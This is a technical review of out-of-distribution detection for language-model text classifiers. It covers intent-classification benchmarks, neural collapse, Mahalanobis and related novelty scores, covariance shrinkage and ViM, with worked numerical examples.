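# Detecting unfamiliar text from the geometry of language-model representations

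## What is an unfamiliar text, and what is neural collapse?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input differs from the data a model was trained on for its task. Text classifiers need it because they assign every input a label from a fixed list. For example, the intent classifier in a banking assistant sorts each customer message into one of the requests the bank supports, such as paying a bill or reporting fraud. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, describe a customer who asks such an assistant for an online television service. The classifier returns one of its supported intents even though none of them covers television.

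The cause is the last step of the computation. The model turns the message into a vector h, and a linear layer turns h into one number per intent, Wh + b. The softmax function converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to 1 over the supported intents, which leaves no probability for "none of these". The usual fix is for the assistant to act on the top intent only when its probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise give a fallback reply.

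Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, measured how well the repair works. Their dataset, CLINC150, has 22,500 queries that cover 150 intents in ten domains, and 1,200 more that match no intent ("how are my sports teams doing"). BERT, an early pretrained language model, classified 96.2% of the supported test queries correctly, but a threshold on its softmax probability caught only 52.3% of the unsupported ones. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, replaced the probability with a distance in the model's vector space. They used RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, and set the threshold to accept 95% of the supported queries. With the distance, they accepted 7.3% of the unsupported queries, compared with 12.5% with the softmax probability,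 so the distance accounts for only part of the improvement since 2019.

Larson and colleagues instead trained the classifier on examples of unsupported queries. BERT caught 40.3% of unsupported queries after training on 100 such examples and 59.2% after 250. Good examples are also hard to collect. When crowd workers were given prompts aimed at unsupported topics, only about 69% of the queries they wrote were unsupported. Much of the research therefore fits the detector to familiar text alone.

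Text is familiar (in-distribution) if it comes from the same source and classes as the data used to build the detector, and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) if it comes from another source or belongs to a class absent from those data. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) makes explicit that the comparison is with the task's own data, not the much larger collection used to pretrain the language model. Television listings are therefore unfamiliar text for the banking assistant even if its model was pretrained on many of them.

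### Kinds of shift

Researchers sort unfamiliar texts by how far they lie from the familiar ones. In a far shift, the unfamiliar text comes from another domain or dataset. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film-review sentiment classifier that receives the question "Who was the first American in space?" In a near shift, the text comes from the same domain but belongs to a new class, as when a system that handles only requests to transfer money receives "What is in my bank accounts?" Researchers use the terms loosely. Podolskiy and colleagues, for example, call any unsupported request "out-of-domain", even if it comes from the same domain.

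Near shifts are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues held back five of the fifteen banking intents in CLINC150, choosing ones similar to those they kept, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples of each remaining intent. The threshold detected 97.0% of far queries and 78.4% of near ones. Shared keywords do not fully explain the confusion. When the researchers masked the words that a held-back intent shared with a similar intent they had kept, the model still assigned a query about the due date of a water bill to the "bill balance" intent, with a confidence of 0.84.

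A different distinction concerns what has changed in the text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide the features of a text x into semantic features φ_s, which depend on its label y, and background features φ_b, which do not. A semantic shift changes φ_s: a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift changes φ_b: a sentiment classifier that learned from film reviews receives book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "movie" has given way to "book". If the two sets of features are independent, the probability that an ideal classifier assigns to a label is

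p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b | y) · p(φ_s | y) · p(y) ∝ p(φ_s | y) · p(y).

The background term drops out because it has the same value for every label. A pure background shift, however large, therefore does not change an ideal classifier's confidence.

Real classifiers come close to this. Arora and colleagues compared the confidence (top softmax probability) of a fine-tuned RoBERTa with the perplexity of a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the familiar texts. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar text as more novel than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5. On a semantic shift between news categories, confidence scored 0.789 and perplexity 0.602. Perplexity did better on a background shift from the short film reviews of the SST-2 dataset to the longer ones of IMDB, scoring 0.979 against 0.662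 for confidence.

A system may not need to flag such a shift. The SST-2 classifier labelled 92.0% of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of its own test reviews, so rejecting all the IMDB reviews would have discarded mostly correct answers. Near shifts are semantic almost by definition, while far shifts can be of either kind and usually combine both. We therefore cannot tell from a high score on a far benchmark which change the detector picked up.

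### From a text to a single vector

A transformer, the type of network behind all these models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a 20-token message yields 240 hidden states. The scores in later sections need one vector per text, called the text embedding, so researchers must choose which tokens and layers to compute it from.

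A text is commonly represented by the hidden state of its first token, the hidden state of its last token, or the average over all tokens, and the suitable choice depends on the architecture. In an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, each token can draw on the whole text, so a special token at the front can serve as a summary. In a decoder such as Llama, a token can draw only on what precedes it, so the last token has access to the message but a token at the front does not. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) adds that training to predict the next token encourages the final hidden state to encode the entire context.

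An ablation in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) supports this for Llama-3.2-3B. Last-token and average embeddings scored within about 0.015 of each other in F1, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1, and each scored higher on one of the two tasks. A trainable token at the front scored 0.301 on one task and 0.000 on the other. There is still no standard method. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) reports the best results from averaging, and *PoolBench* (2026) evaluates 19 ways of combining a decoder's hidden states.

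Those comparisons concern classification and general-purpose embeddings. For detection the choice can matter far more, as Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, used newsgroup posts as the unfamiliar texts, and changed nothing but the embedding:

| Tokens | Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First token | Last layer | 0.905 |
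| Average of all tokens | Last layer | 0.932 |
| First token | All layers | 0.943 |
| Average of all tokens | All layers | 0.9999 |

The method's average gain was smaller than its gain on that pair of datasets. Over four familiar datasets, the mean AUROC rose from 0.967 to 0.993, mostly because of improvements on background shifts. The AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.976 between SST-2 and IMDB, but only from 0.834 to 0.838 between news categories. The last-layer vector of the first token feeds the classifier, so training shapes it most directly for the labels, and Arora and colleagues' formula suggests what the vector would lose as a result.

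A text's embedding depends on the model's weights as well as on which vector is chosen. In pretraining, a model learns to fill in hidden words (BERT, RoBERTa) or predict the next word (Llama) in a large, general collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on the task's data, typically with a new linear layer on top and a loss of −log p(correct class). The updates that lower this loss can also change the embeddings. Some methods train only small matrices inserted into the network and leave the original weights unchanged, but the embeddings still change, and such a model counts here as fine-tuned.

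A frozen model keeps its pretrained weights. The detector still needs familiar texts to compute their average embedding and spread. Uppaal and colleagues call this setup "zero-shot" because no data are used to update the model's parameters. Comparing a frozen model with its fine-tuned counterpart is the natural way to test how training on labels affects detection.

### AUROC and FPR95

A detector gives each text a novelty score, and AUROC is one of two figures that summarize how well these scores separate familiar from unfamiliar texts. Suppose 20 familiar texts score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and four unfamiliar texts score 12.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. There are 80 ways to pair an unfamiliar text with a familiar one. The unfamiliar text has the higher score in 12 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 70 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 70/80 = 0.875.

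AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working system must set one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar texts that the system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar texts. In the example, the system accepts every text with a score up to 19. That includes two of the four unfamiliar texts, at 12.5 and 18.5, so the FPR95 is 50%. A system with a seemingly good AUROC can therefore still accept half of the unfamiliar texts.

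Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and the choice changes the error rate. If unfamiliar text is the positive class, the threshold must catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, and the error rate is the share of familiar texts that the system wrongly flags. The example has only four unfamiliar texts, so the system must catch all of them. It then also flags the eight familiar texts with scores from 13 to 20, which gives a rate of 40% instead of 50%. Papers may use the same name for both versions of the metric. Liu and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" at 95% recall with familiar text as the positive class, while Arora and colleagues use the term with unfamiliar text as the positive class.

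Podolskiy and colleagues computed both versions of FPR95, and their CLINC150 results show that the choice can reverse a ranking. They used a small convolutional network and scored novelty by softmax probability and by distance. Distance had the lower error when unfamiliar text was the positive class (16.4% against 26.4%), but softmax probability had the lower error when familiar text was (24.4% against 27.8%). This report uses FPR95 to mean the share of unfamiliar texts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

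### The four properties of neural collapse

Training on labels changes the geometry of the embeddings, and the extreme form of this change has a precise description. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of image classifier on seven standard image datasets. They trained for 300 to 350 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. Four regularities, which they named neural collapse, appeared in the last layer before the classifier.

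Write h for the embedding of a training example, μ_c for the mean embedding of class c, μ_G for the overall mean and C for the number of classes. Two matrices describe the spread, one within classes and one between them:

S_W = average over examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ

S_B = average over classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

The first property, NC1, is that S_W goes to zero, so every example of a class ends up at the class mean. Since the scale of the embeddings can change during training, Papyan and colleagues tracked the ratio Tr(S_W S_B⁺)/C, where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and S_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse, used because S_B is zero in most directions and so has no ordinary inverse. In one dimension, with two classes at −1 and +1 and a variance of 0.25 within each, S_B is 1 and the ratio is 0.25/2 = 0.125. Dividing the standard deviation within each class by ten reduces the ratio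 to 0.00125, while multiplying all the embeddings by ten leaves it unchanged. However, S_B⁺ is zero in every direction that the class means do not span, so familiar texts could keep varying in those directions without changing the ratio.

NC2 concerns the means. Measured from μ_G, they approach equal lengths, and every pair approaches the same angle, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1). The value follows from the symmetry. Scale the C centred means to length 1 and call their common cosine k. Centred means add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well:

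0 = C + C(C − 1)k, hence k = −1/(C − 1).

This arrangement, called a simplex equiangular tight frame, puts the vectors as far apart as equal angles allow. With two classes the vectors point in opposite directions, with three they form a triangle with 120° between them, and with four they point to the corners of a tetrahedron. With the 150 intents of CLINC150, the cosine between any two class vectors would be −1/149, or about −0.007, so they would be almost at right angles.

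Under NC3 the classifier's weights align with the centred means. If M is the matrix whose columns are the vectors μ_c − μ_G, then Wᵀ and M become equal once each is divided by its overall size. NC4 says that the network's decision becomes the nearest-mean rule: the class with the largest output w_c·h + b_c is the class that minimises ‖h − μ_c‖. One can see why by expanding the squared distance:

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G)·(μ_c − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖².

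The first term does not depend on the class, and under NC2 neither does the last. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest product in the middle term, and a classifier aligned with the means computes that product. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) suggests tracking NC4 as the share of examples on which the classifier and the nearest-mean rule disagree. However, the nearest-mean rule assigns an intent to every message, including those far from all the means.

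### When to expect collapse

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers have usually observed the pattern:

- The number of classes is at most d + 1, where d is the length of the embedding, because C points in a simplex frame need C − 1 dimensions.
- Every class has the same number of training examples.
- The labels are clean, so that near-identical inputs do not belong to different classes.
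- Training goes on past zero error, towards zero loss.

Later studies have relaxed each of these conditions, so they should be read as the setting in which full collapse is expected, not as strict requirements. An intent classifier can easily meet the first two, but clean labels are less certain in practice. RoBERTa's 768 dimensions have room for 769 classes, and CLINC150 has 100 training queries for each of its 150 intents.

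The main doubt is whether text classifiers are trained for long enough to collapse. Uppaal and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 passes through the data and Arora and colleagues for 3, whereas the image experiments used hundreds. These counts are hard to compare because a pretrained model starts much closer to a solution, so we can only tell how far a given text classifier has collapsed by measuring it. Next-token prediction, the pretraining task of large generative models, meets none of the four conditions. In Wu and Papyan's experiments, the vocabulary had 29,233 tokens of very unequal frequency, while the embeddings had at most 1,024 dimensions, and the same opening words often led to different continuations.

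### Two opposite predictions

Collapse could plausibly help detection. Podolskiy and colleagues attribute their results on intent data to the dense clusters that familiar utterances form after fine-tuning, which make anything outside them easy to spot. For example, if the texts of a class scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1, an unfamiliar text at distance 1 from the mean looks ordinary. If collapse reduces the standard deviation to 0.1 and the unfamiliar text stays where it is, that text is now ten standard deviations from the mean.

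But collapse may also move the embeddings of unfamiliar texts. Under complete collapse, the embedding of a familiar text encodes only its class. The network has learned to discard topic, style and length where they don't help predict the label. It applies the same weights to an unfamiliar text, so it may discard the very features that make the text unfamiliar. Uppaal and colleagues report that each domain forms its own cluster in the frozen RoBERTa model, while fine-tuning splits the familiar domain into separate class clusters and leaves unfamiliar texts in the space between the classes they most resemble.

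The four properties describe only the training texts, so they are not enough to decide between these accounts. They do not determine where an unfamiliar text's representation will lie, or even how tightly new familiar texts will cluster around the class means. Detection improves if fine-tuning moves familiar texts towards the class means faster than it moves unfamiliar ones, and worsens if it moves both equally fast.

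## How does distance to class means become a novelty score?

The nearest-mean rule uses the distances from a text to the class means only to pick the closest class. A novelty detector uses the smallest distance itself. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the form that most later work starts from. They designed it for image classifiers, and Podolskiy and colleagues applied it to intent detection. The model needs no further training:

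1. Compute the embedding h of every training text.
2. Average the embeddings of each class c to obtain its class mean μ_c.
3. Pool the differences between the embeddings and their class means over all classes, and compute the within-class covariance matrix S_W.
4. For a new text, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and keep the smallest: D(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c).
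5. Compute D for familiar texts that played no part in steps 2 and 3, and set the threshold so that 95% of them fall below it. Reject any new text that scores above it.

The inverse matrix in step 4 rescales each direction by how much familiar texts vary along it. If v_i are the principal directions of the within-class differences (the eigenvectors of S_W) and λ_i the variances along them, the squared distance to a class mean is

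(h − μ_c)ᵀ S_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c) = Σ_i [v_i · (h − μ_c)]² / λ_i.

When h comes from a training text and μ_c is the mean of that text's own class, each direction adds 1 on average to the squared distance. The average squared distance of the training texts therefore equals the number of dimensions, 768 for RoBERTa-base.

All classes share one matrix because a single class rarely has enough texts for its own. The 100 training queries of a CLINC150 intent, for example, vary in at most 99 of RoBERTa's 768 dimensions. Sharing the matrix also means that adding a class takes little computation. If a bank's assistant gains a new intent, Lee and colleagues' method computes one more mean and updates S_W, without retraining the network.

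### A worked example

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the class means are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and S_W = diag(1, 0.04). Familiar texts then scatter around their class means with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.2 along the second. Point A = (1, 0) lies between the two means, and point B = (4, 1) lies close to (4, 0). Both points have (4, 0) as their nearest class mean.

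A's Euclidean distance from that mean is 3 and B's is 1, so Euclidean distance ranks A as more novel. The squared Mahalanobis distances are 3²/1 = 9 for A and 1²/0.04 = 25 for B. This reverses the ranking, because A is three standard deviations from the mean and B is five. If the classes are Gaussian, 95% of familiar texts have a D below about 6, so a detector with that threshold rejects both points. A Euclidean threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts would be about 2, so it would accept B.

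The example also shows what the softmax probability leaves out. Suppose the classes are equally common. The log-probability of h under the Gaussian for class c is, apart from a constant, minus half the squared distance:

−½ hᵀS_W⁻¹h + μ_cᵀS_W⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀS_W⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we convert these values to class probabilities. The rest has the form w_c·h + b_c, which gives a softmax classifier. But the cancelled term grows fastest as h moves away from all the familiar data. In the example, softmax assigns A to the right-hand class with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 99.97%, and B with a probability even closer to 1.

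Lee and colleagues used this equivalence to motivate their Gaussian model. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but a softmax classifier can also work well on classes that are not Gaussian. The evidence for the score is mainly empirical and first came from images. Lee and colleagues tested a network trained on the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, using photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 0.899 for softmax probability and 0.939 for the distance, rising to 0.991 when they also perturbed the pixels and combined distances from several layers. Pixel perturbation has no direct counterpart in text, which consists of discrete tokens, so Podolskiy and colleagues use the distance without it.

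### Variants that weight the directions differently

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the Gaussian explanation. They argued that a softmax classifier mostly compares angles, so its classes spread out along rays from the origin and should not share a covariance. They looked for another reason why the score works, using the same pair of image datasets. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.1% with only the first 9 principal directions and 20.5% with only the other 503. But the other 503 were better for detection, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881 for the first 9. The score therefore seemed to draw on information that the classifier hardly used.

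Two variants came out of this analysis. The partial distance keeps only some of the terms in the sum over directions, usually those with small variance:

D_part(h) = min_c Σ_{i>m} [v_i · (h − μ_c)]² / λ_i.

The marginal distance ignores the labels. It uses the overall mean μ_G and the covariance S_T of all training embeddings around it:

D_marg(h) = (h − μ_G)ᵀ S_T⁻¹ (h − μ_G).

On the image pair, the marginal and class-wise distances both scored 0.939. Podolskiy and colleagues also found little difference between the variants on text with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. All the variants did much better than Euclidean distance, and the marginal version's performance fell less when there were fewer training texts.

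Without labels, however, a gap between classes looks like the centre of the data. If the two classes in the example are equally large, μ_G is the origin and S_T = S_W + S_B = diag(1, 0.04) + diag(16, 0) = diag(17, 0.04). The marginal score is then 1/17, or about 0.06, for A and 16/17 + 25, or about 25.9, for B. A scores as less novel than the class means, which score about 0.94.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used the marginal distance as a background to subtract:

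D_rel(h) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − D_marg(h).

Apart from constants, this score compares how well the nearest class's model fits the embedding with how well a single model of all the familiar data fits it. In directions where the classes don't differ, the two models have nearly the same mean and variance, so the contributions from those directions cancel.

A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows why that matters. They drew points from two familiar classes in 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each dimension. The class means were at −1 and +1 in the first dimension, the unfamiliar points were centred at −3 and +3, and the other 1,023 dimensions had the same distribution for all points. An unfamiliar point is typically about 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first dimension, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The other dimensions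 add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45, so chance variation often hides the difference. The class-wise distance had an AUROC of 0.831, while the relative distance separated the familiar and unfamiliar points perfectly.

The cancellation has a cost, as the two points from the example show. The table also includes the cosine score, defined below.

| Novelty score | A = (1, 0) | B = (4, 1) | Class mean (4, 0) |
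|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to nearest mean | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Class-wise Mahalanobis, squared | 9 | 25 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.06 | 25.9 | 0.94 |
| Partial, second axis only | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Relative | 8.9 | −0.94 | −0.94 |
| 1 − cosine to nearest mean | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The relative distance gives B the same score as the class mean, because B deviates only along an axis on which the classes do not differ. The partial and marginal distances flag B but not A, and only the class-wise Mahalanobis distance flags both.

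This helps to explain why the image experiments seem to disagree. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the signal in the low-variance directions, but Ren and colleagues found it in the 120 directions with the most variance when they trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. House numbers are a far shift from photographs of objects, and can deviate in directions where the familiar images hardly vary. CIFAR-10 is a near shift from CIFAR-100, since both contain everyday objects and animals. For this pair, the marginal distance scored 0.529, close to chance, while the class-wise distance scored 0.750 and the relative distance 0.811.

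Which directions are most useful for detection depends on the model as well as the type of shift. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) removed directions one after another from the embeddings of several image models. Detection worked well with only a few high-variance directions for some models, but required most of the directions for others. For one model, it worked best with mainly the low-variance directions. A cut-off for the partial distance that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

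On text, Ren and colleagues found that the relative distance gave a large benefit only before fine-tuning. It raised the AUROC of a frozen BERT on CLINC150 from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the class-wise distance scored 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the directions that the subtraction would otherwise cancel.

### Scores without a covariance matrix

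Cosine scores compare directions and ignore length. The novelty of a text is 1 − max_c cos(h, μ_c) if we compare it with the class means, or 1 − max_j cos(h, h_j) if we compare it with every training text h_j. Neither version requires a covariance matrix. A has a cosine novelty of 0 because it happens to lie on the line from the origin to a class mean. By contrast, a point halfway between two class means has a cosine of only 0.71 with each if the means have equal length and are at right angles, as they nearly are in a collapsed classifier with many classes.

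The k-nearest-neighbour score drops the class means as well. Uppaal and colleagues divide every embedding by its length, u = h/‖h‖, and use the distance from the new text to its k-th nearest training text:

D_kNN(h) = ‖u − u_(k)‖.

For vectors of length 1, ‖u − u_j‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, u_j), so with k = 1, ranking texts by the score is equivalent to ranking them by their cosine to the nearest training text. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single mislabelled or odd training text.

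The neighbour score can follow clusters of any shape, whereas the Mahalanobis distance treats every class as an ellipsoid of the same shape and orientation. However, it requires more storage and a search through the stored embeddings. For CLINC150 and RoBERTa-base, the detector must store 15,000 embeddings, or about 11.5 million numbers, compared with about 0.4 million for the 150 class means and the covariance matrix. The neighbour score also weights all directions equally, so a small deviation has little effect on it even along a direction in which familiar texts barely vary.

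### Estimating the covariance

A covariance matrix for 768-dimensional embeddings has 295,296 distinct entries. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size in larger generative models, it has about 8.4 million. The number of training texts also limits the matrix's rank. Once we subtract the C class means, N texts can vary in at most N − C directions, so 60 queries from 12 classes vary in at most 48 directions out of 768. S_W therefore has zero variance in at least 720 directions, so it has no inverse.

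*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) examines this setting. On ROSTD, a dialogue dataset with 12 familiar classes, the score performed poorly when the covariance was computed from 60 training queries, five per class. The paper attributes part of the failure to the singular covariance matrix and to the usual workaround, the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and leaves the zeros at zero.

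The pseudo-inverse can make the detector ignore the most unusual deviations. If every training text in the worked example had a second coordinate of 0, the estimate would be diag(1, 0). Its pseudo-inverse is also diag(1, 0), so B's score would fall from 25 to 0. If the estimated variance of the second coordinate were 0.0001 instead, B would score 10,000. A tiny difference in the estimate can therefore determine whether a direction dominates the score or has no effect on it.

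Shrinkage avoids the jump by mixing the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

S_α = (1 − α) S_W + α (Tr(S_W)/d) I,

where d is the number of dimensions and α lies between 0 and 1. Every direction receives some variance, so the inverse exists for any α above 0. With the singular estimate diag(1, 0) and α = 0.1, the result is diag(0.95, 0.05), and B scores 20 instead of 0.

Too much shrinkage brings the score back towards Euclidean distance. With the original matrix diag(1, 0.04), the squared distances of A and B are 9/(1 − 0.48α) and 1/(0.04 + 0.48α). They are equal at α ≈ 0.13, and above that value A ranks as more novel than B. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* also considers, chooses α to minimise the expected squared error between the shrunken matrix and the true covariance. This needs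 no unfamiliar texts, but the α it chooses is not necessarily the one that detects them best.

A different response is to drop the directions with the smallest variances before inverting. *ReMaD* (2026) does this with a reduced-rank inverse, on the grounds that dividing by tiny variances magnifies noise. Yet Kamoi and Kobayashi found most of their signal in low-variance directions. Both can be right, because a low-variance direction is useful if we can estimate its variance reliably and harmful otherwise. Outliers in the training data cause the opposite error by inflating the variance of some directions, which hides real deviations there. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) proposes correcting for them by adjusting the matrix for each new input, but only outside the main directions of the familiar data.

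Estimation error matters even when the matrix has an inverse. Suppose the 15,000 training queries of CLINC150 had exactly Gaussian embeddings. In 768 dimensions, the training queries' squared distances from their class means would average 768, but those of new familiar queries would average about 826, because the matrix fits the queries used to compute it. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training queries would be about 830 and would reject nearly half of the new familiar queries. In 4,096 dimensions, the averages would be 4,096 and about 5,770, and a threshold set the same way would reject almost all new familiar queries. Step 5 therefore needs held-out texts.

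Neural collapse can add to the problem if the network overfits, because the training texts can then contract much more than new texts from the same classes. Podolskiy and colleagues likewise warn that overfitting can spoil the geometry on which the distance depends. If the standard deviation along the second axis falls to 0.01 for training texts but stays at 0.2 for new familiar ones, that axis adds 0.04/0.0001 = 400 to the average new familiar text's score, compared with A's total of 9. Resetting the threshold on held-out texts would restore the 95% acceptance rate, but the detector would then accept A. The ranking would not change if all variances shrank by the same factor and the embeddings of new texts otherwise stayed where they were, because every distance would grow by the same factor.

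### Normalisation and the relative distance on images

Recent studies have asked which properties of the embeddings make Mahalanobis scores succeed or fail. The following results all come from image models. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared 44 classifiers for ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and traced much of the variation in how well the scores worked to the length of the embeddings. If a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all its embeddings would have about the same length, with a squared length close to Tr(S_W) + ‖μ_c‖². In several models, lengths varied much more than that, both within and between classes. In SwinV2-B, one of these models, images with short embeddings received low novelty scores whether or not they were familiar.

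Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every embedding by its length before computing the means and the covariance. This lowered the FPR95 of the class-wise distance from 42.5% to 34.9% on average across all 44 models and five unfamiliar datasets, and from 41.6% to 26.7% for SwinV2-B. Three models got worse, two of which already had embedding lengths roughly matching what a Gaussian predicts. The relative distance improved less, from 41.8% to 38.9%, so it went from slightly better than the class-wise distance to worse. The k-nearest-neighbour score already uses normalised embeddings but had an FPR95 of 48.9%, so normalisation alone does not explain the result, and the covariance still contributes.

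Normalisation also discards any information the length carried about novelty. In the worked example, it moves both A and the centre of the right-hand class to (1, 0), so no later calculation can separate them.

Janiak and colleagues vary the degree of normalization by replacing h with h/‖h‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the embedding unchanged and β = 1 gives it length 1. They searched values of β from −2 to 2, and the best value differed widely between models and datasets. Since a detector normally has no unfamiliar examples to tune on, they chose β using two measurements of the familiar data. One is the local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which an embedding's neighbours spread out. The other is how steeply the variances in S_W fall from the largest to the smallest.

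Models with a lower product of the two measurements tended to have better detection. But for a given model, Janiak and colleagues choose β at the product's most pronounced turning point, which is usually a maximum. The correlation between models therefore doesn't justify the rule. The evidence for it is that it worked on the models tested, though the gain was small. Over 12 models, the average FPR95 of the class-wise distance was 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β.

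Without normalisation, the relative distance averaged the same 37.2% on those 12 models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its largest gains were on models pretrained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. Ren and colleagues' BERT results show the same pattern, so this finding seems more likely to carry over to text than a particular value of β.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) adds a variance term based on neural collapse. A familiar image should be close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, so its distances to the class means should vary a lot. An unfamiliar image may be moderately far from every mean, so its distances vary less. In the worked example, the squared distances to the two means are 9 and 25 for A (variance 64), 25 and 89 for B (variance 1,024), and 0 and 64 for a text at a class mean (variance 1,024). The new term therefore distinguishes A from the text at a class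 mean, but B has the same variance as that text and can be detected only by its distance to the nearest mean.

The combined score did better than earlier Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Kim and Yoon found a weaker contrast in variance on ImageNet with transformers that have 768-dimensional embeddings. That is too few dimensions for 1,000 class means to form a simplex frame. For text, the argument also depends on how close the classifier comes to collapse.

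## What do subspace residuals and vector lengths add?

Distance scores measure how far an embedding lies from the class means. Neural collapse suggests two other signs that a text is unfamiliar. Part of its embedding may lie outside the subspace that the familiar classes occupy, and the embedding vector may be unusually short. Researchers developed scores based on these signs for image classifiers and have tested only some of them on text.

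When collapse is complete, every familiar embedding sits at one of the C class means. Once centred, these means span only C − 1 dimensions, so the remaining directions are empty. The 150 intents of CLINC150 would occupy 149 of RoBERTa-base's 768 dimensions and leave 619 empty. A two-class sentiment classifier would leave 767 empty.

Under NC3, the classifier's weights W align with the centred means, so Wv = 0 for any vector v at right angles to all the means. Adding v to a representation h therefore leaves the classifier's outputs and the softmax probability unchanged, however long v is.

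*Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) argues that familiar inputs should have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones. In a simplex frame of C classes, two centred class means of length ρ are ρ√(2C/(C − 1)) apart, so the classes can only move apart if their embeddings get longer. Training therefore pushes familiar embeddings outwards. Unfamiliar embeddings play no part in training and should stay closer to the origin, though this is a hypothesis and does not follow from neural collapse.

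The points A = (1, 0) and B = (4, 1) from the worked example show that the two signs can disagree. The class means (4, 0) and (−4, 0) span only the first axis, so a point's residual is the absolute value of its second coordinate. About 95% of familiar texts have a residual below 0.39, so the residual test flags B (residual 1) but not A (residual 0). About 95% have a length above 2.4, so the length test flags A (length 1) but not B (length 4.12).

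### ViM

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the residual with the classifier's outputs, or logits. The method needs a trained classifier and its training data, but no further training:

1. Move the origin to o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix, so that the logits become W(h − o) with no separate bias.
2. Find the D directions from o along which the training embeddings are largest on average. These directions span the principal subspace.
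3. For a new input, compute r(h), the length of the part of h − o that lies outside the subspace. This is the residual score.
4. Multiply it by a constant a to obtain a "virtual logit", l₀ = a·r(h). The constant is the average largest logit of the training examples divided by their average residual.
5. Add l₀ to the C real logits, apply softmax, and use the probability of the extra class as the novelty score.

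The constant matters because softmax is sensitive to scale. Without it, a residual of 0.5 would have almost no effect next to a logit of 16. The final score is

ViM(h) = exp(l₀) / (exp(l₀) + Σ_c exp(l_c)).

If we divide this probability by one minus itself and take the logarithm, the ranking stays the same and the score becomes

a·r(h) − log Σ_c exp(l_c).

The second term is the energy score, an older detection method that uses only the logits. An input therefore looks novel if it has a large residual, small logits or both.

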